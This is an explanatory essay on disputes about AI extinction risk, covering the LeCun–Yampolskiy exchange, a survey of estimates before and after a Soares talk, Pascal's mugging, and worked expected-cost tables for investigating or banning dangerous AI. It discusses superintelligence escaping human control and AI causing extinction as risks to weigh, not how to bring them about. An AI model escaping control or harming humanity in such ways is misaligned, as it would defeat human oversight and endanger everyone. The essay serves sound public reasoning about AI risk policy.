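The disagreement between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to keep pace, as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy replies that this history doesn't apply to a disaster that leaves no second chance. He also compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because he thinks nobody could guarantee it. By asking for a guarantee, he places the burden of proof on those who expect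 safety, whereas LeCun claims that the risks are manageable, which doesn't require a guarantee.

Pessimists used slightly more premises per conclusion than optimists (5.85 versus 5.47). Koçak and colleagues suggest that the pessimists may have felt they had to argue at greater length, as we would expect if they thought their audience put the burden of proof on them. But the difference is small, and pessimistic conclusions might need more steps.

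Koçak and colleagues are hopeful that research can narrow disputes about causes and time can narrow those about forecasts. The adversarial collaboration gives less reason for hope, since its participants also disagreed about what kind of evidence to trust. The podcast study could easily miss this kind of disagreement because it sorts premises into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, so a disagreement about which outcome to expect by default would probably be classified as a forecast. About three-quarters of the conclusions also rested on at least one premise that the guest never stated. Language models inferred these premises and did the sorting, and two people checked the extracted arguments for a sample of 30 speakers.

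### Changing people's estimates

People who have not already taken a side are easier to persuade. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Muehlhauser's Singularity Institute. After his 13-minute talk, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

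The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. People were told to assume that nobody outside the AI companies would do much to stop them, which probably raised both figures.

| How much they already knew of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
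| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Familiarity made no significant difference to estimates before the event, so newcomers weren't just catching up with everyone else. They may have moved more because the experts had already taken the arguments into account, or because newcomers were easier for a confident speaker to sway. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, because it had no comparison group that heard a different talk. The audience had also chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, the speaker was one of the survey's two authors, and the fall among experts comes from just two people.

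Kestin and Soares also found that people felt more confident in their estimates afterwards, newcomers most of all. They see this as a sign that people had really revised their beliefs. They may be right, but a persuasive talk for the other side could also have raised people's confidence.

Hearing counterarguments seems to affect how people judge AI risk. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, describes a survey of about 570 people. When arguments for AI risk came with counterarguments, people lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of 1.3 percent. Whether people answered with a slider, buttons or a text box also affected their estimates, so such small shifts may be weak evidence of what people believe.

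### Precaution on weak evidence

People can agree on what to do about a possible disaster even if they disagree about how likely it is. Most homeowners buy fire insurance even though they don't expect a fire. In the adversarial collaboration, one participant wrote that a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance, because both were far too high.

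A common argument for precaution uses this point to shift the burden of proof. Nobody knows of any barrier that makes superhuman AI impossible, and nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it. According to the argument, even a 1 percent chance that someone will build it within ten years makes the danger credible and warrants urgent investigation. Anyone who wants to do nothing then has to show that disaster is not a serious possibility, while those who are worried need only show that it is.

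The 1 percent in this argument is the chance that someone builds the machine, which is higher than the chance of disaster. If such a machine had a 1 in 10 chance of leading to disaster, the overall chance of disaster would be 0.1 percent. That is still close to the sceptics' estimate, and few people would board a plane with a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing.

Critics object that this reasoning would justify fear of anything. In an extreme case that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to use magic to torture trillions of people unless you hand over your wallet. You can't be certain that he is lying, and if he makes the threat large enough, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to justify paying him. An alarming story about AI could likewise persuade people because the disaster it describes is so large, even if the evidence for it is poor.

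Three differences weaken the comparison. First, the mugger has no evidence apart from his threat, while large companies are spending enormous sums to build superhuman AI and leading scientists in the field take the danger seriously. Companies may exaggerate how close they are to attract investors, but the machines they have already built are real. Second, a probability of 0.1 percent is far higher than the odds that a stranger can do magic. Third, the mugger might just as well punish you for paying, so his threat doesn't help you decide whether to pay, but studying a machine before releasing it seems much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it.

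That last difference is weaker for drastic measures such as a ban on AI, which could delay cures for diseases or push the work into secret military laboratories. A fair calculation has to include the small chances of disaster on both sides.

Some critics accept that a 1 percent risk would matter but think research on it is a waste, because nobody can study a machine that doesn't exist. The objection was stronger before researchers had capable systems to test. It still applies to questions that researchers could answer only by studying a superhuman machine.

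### When to investigate and when to prohibit

A simple calculation shows how a weak intuition can justify one precaution and not another. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 units. A ban would certainly prevent it, but would cost 100 units in lost benefits. An investigation would cost 1 unit. If the technology is dangerous, the investigation has a 50 percent chance of revealing this in time for a ban, and if the technology is safe, it never raises a false alarm. With p as the chance that the technology is dangerous, the expected costs are:

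- doing nothing: 1,000p
- investigating: 1 + p × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000) = 1 + 550p
- banning it now: 100

| Chance of danger | Do nothing | Investigate | Ban now | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1%, a sceptic's starting estimate | 1.0 | 1.55 | 100 | Do nothing |
| 0.3%, after an intuition with a likelihood ratio of 3 | 3.0 | 2.65 | 100 | Investigate |
| 25%, a concerned person's starting estimate | 250 | 138.5 | 100 | Ban now |

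Investigation becomes worthwhile when the estimated risk exceeds about 0.22 percent, and an immediate ban only when it exceeds 18 percent. The sceptic's intuition raises her estimate above the first threshold but leaves it far below the second. If the intuition had a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, her estimate would rise to 0.11 percent, and doing nothing would still be the best option.

Investigation takes so much less evidence to justify because it does little harm and leaves the other choices open. A better investigation would weaken the case for an immediate ban. If it were certain to reveal any danger in time, it would be preferable to a ban even at a 25 percent probability of danger. A ban would become attractive at a lower probability if the investigation were likely to miss the danger, as METR's reviewers feared Anthropic's methods might.

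The result also depends heavily on the size of the loss assigned to the disaster, as the critics would expect. If extinction counts as 1,000,000 units instead of 1,000, an immediate ban is the best option even when the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent, with an expected loss of 100 against about 501 for investigating and 1,000 for doing nothing. But if the ban had its own 0.1 percent chance of causing an equally bad disaster, its expected loss would be 1,100, more than that of doing nothing. With stakes this large, the answer depends on small, unreliable probabilities of disaster with or without a ban, so the calculation is a poor reason for drastic action.

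The burden of proof can therefore fall on different sides for different decisions. Courts make the prosecution prove guilt because they consider it worse to jail an innocent person than to free a guilty one. Drug regulators make the manufacturer prove safety because patients may die if a drug is harmful and the manufacturer is best placed to test it. An AI company that wants to release a much more capable system resembles the manufacturer, because it can test the system and much of the harm would fall on other people. Someone who wants to permanently ban a whole field of research has more to prove than someone who asks for a month of tests.

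Another reason to ask a lot of each company is that when several can act independently, the one that most underestimates the danger decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* addresses this problem. Suppose five companies could each release the same dangerous system, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. To bring that down to 10 percent, each company would have to cut its own chance of error to about 2 percent, so it should demand stronger evidence of safety than if it were the only one.
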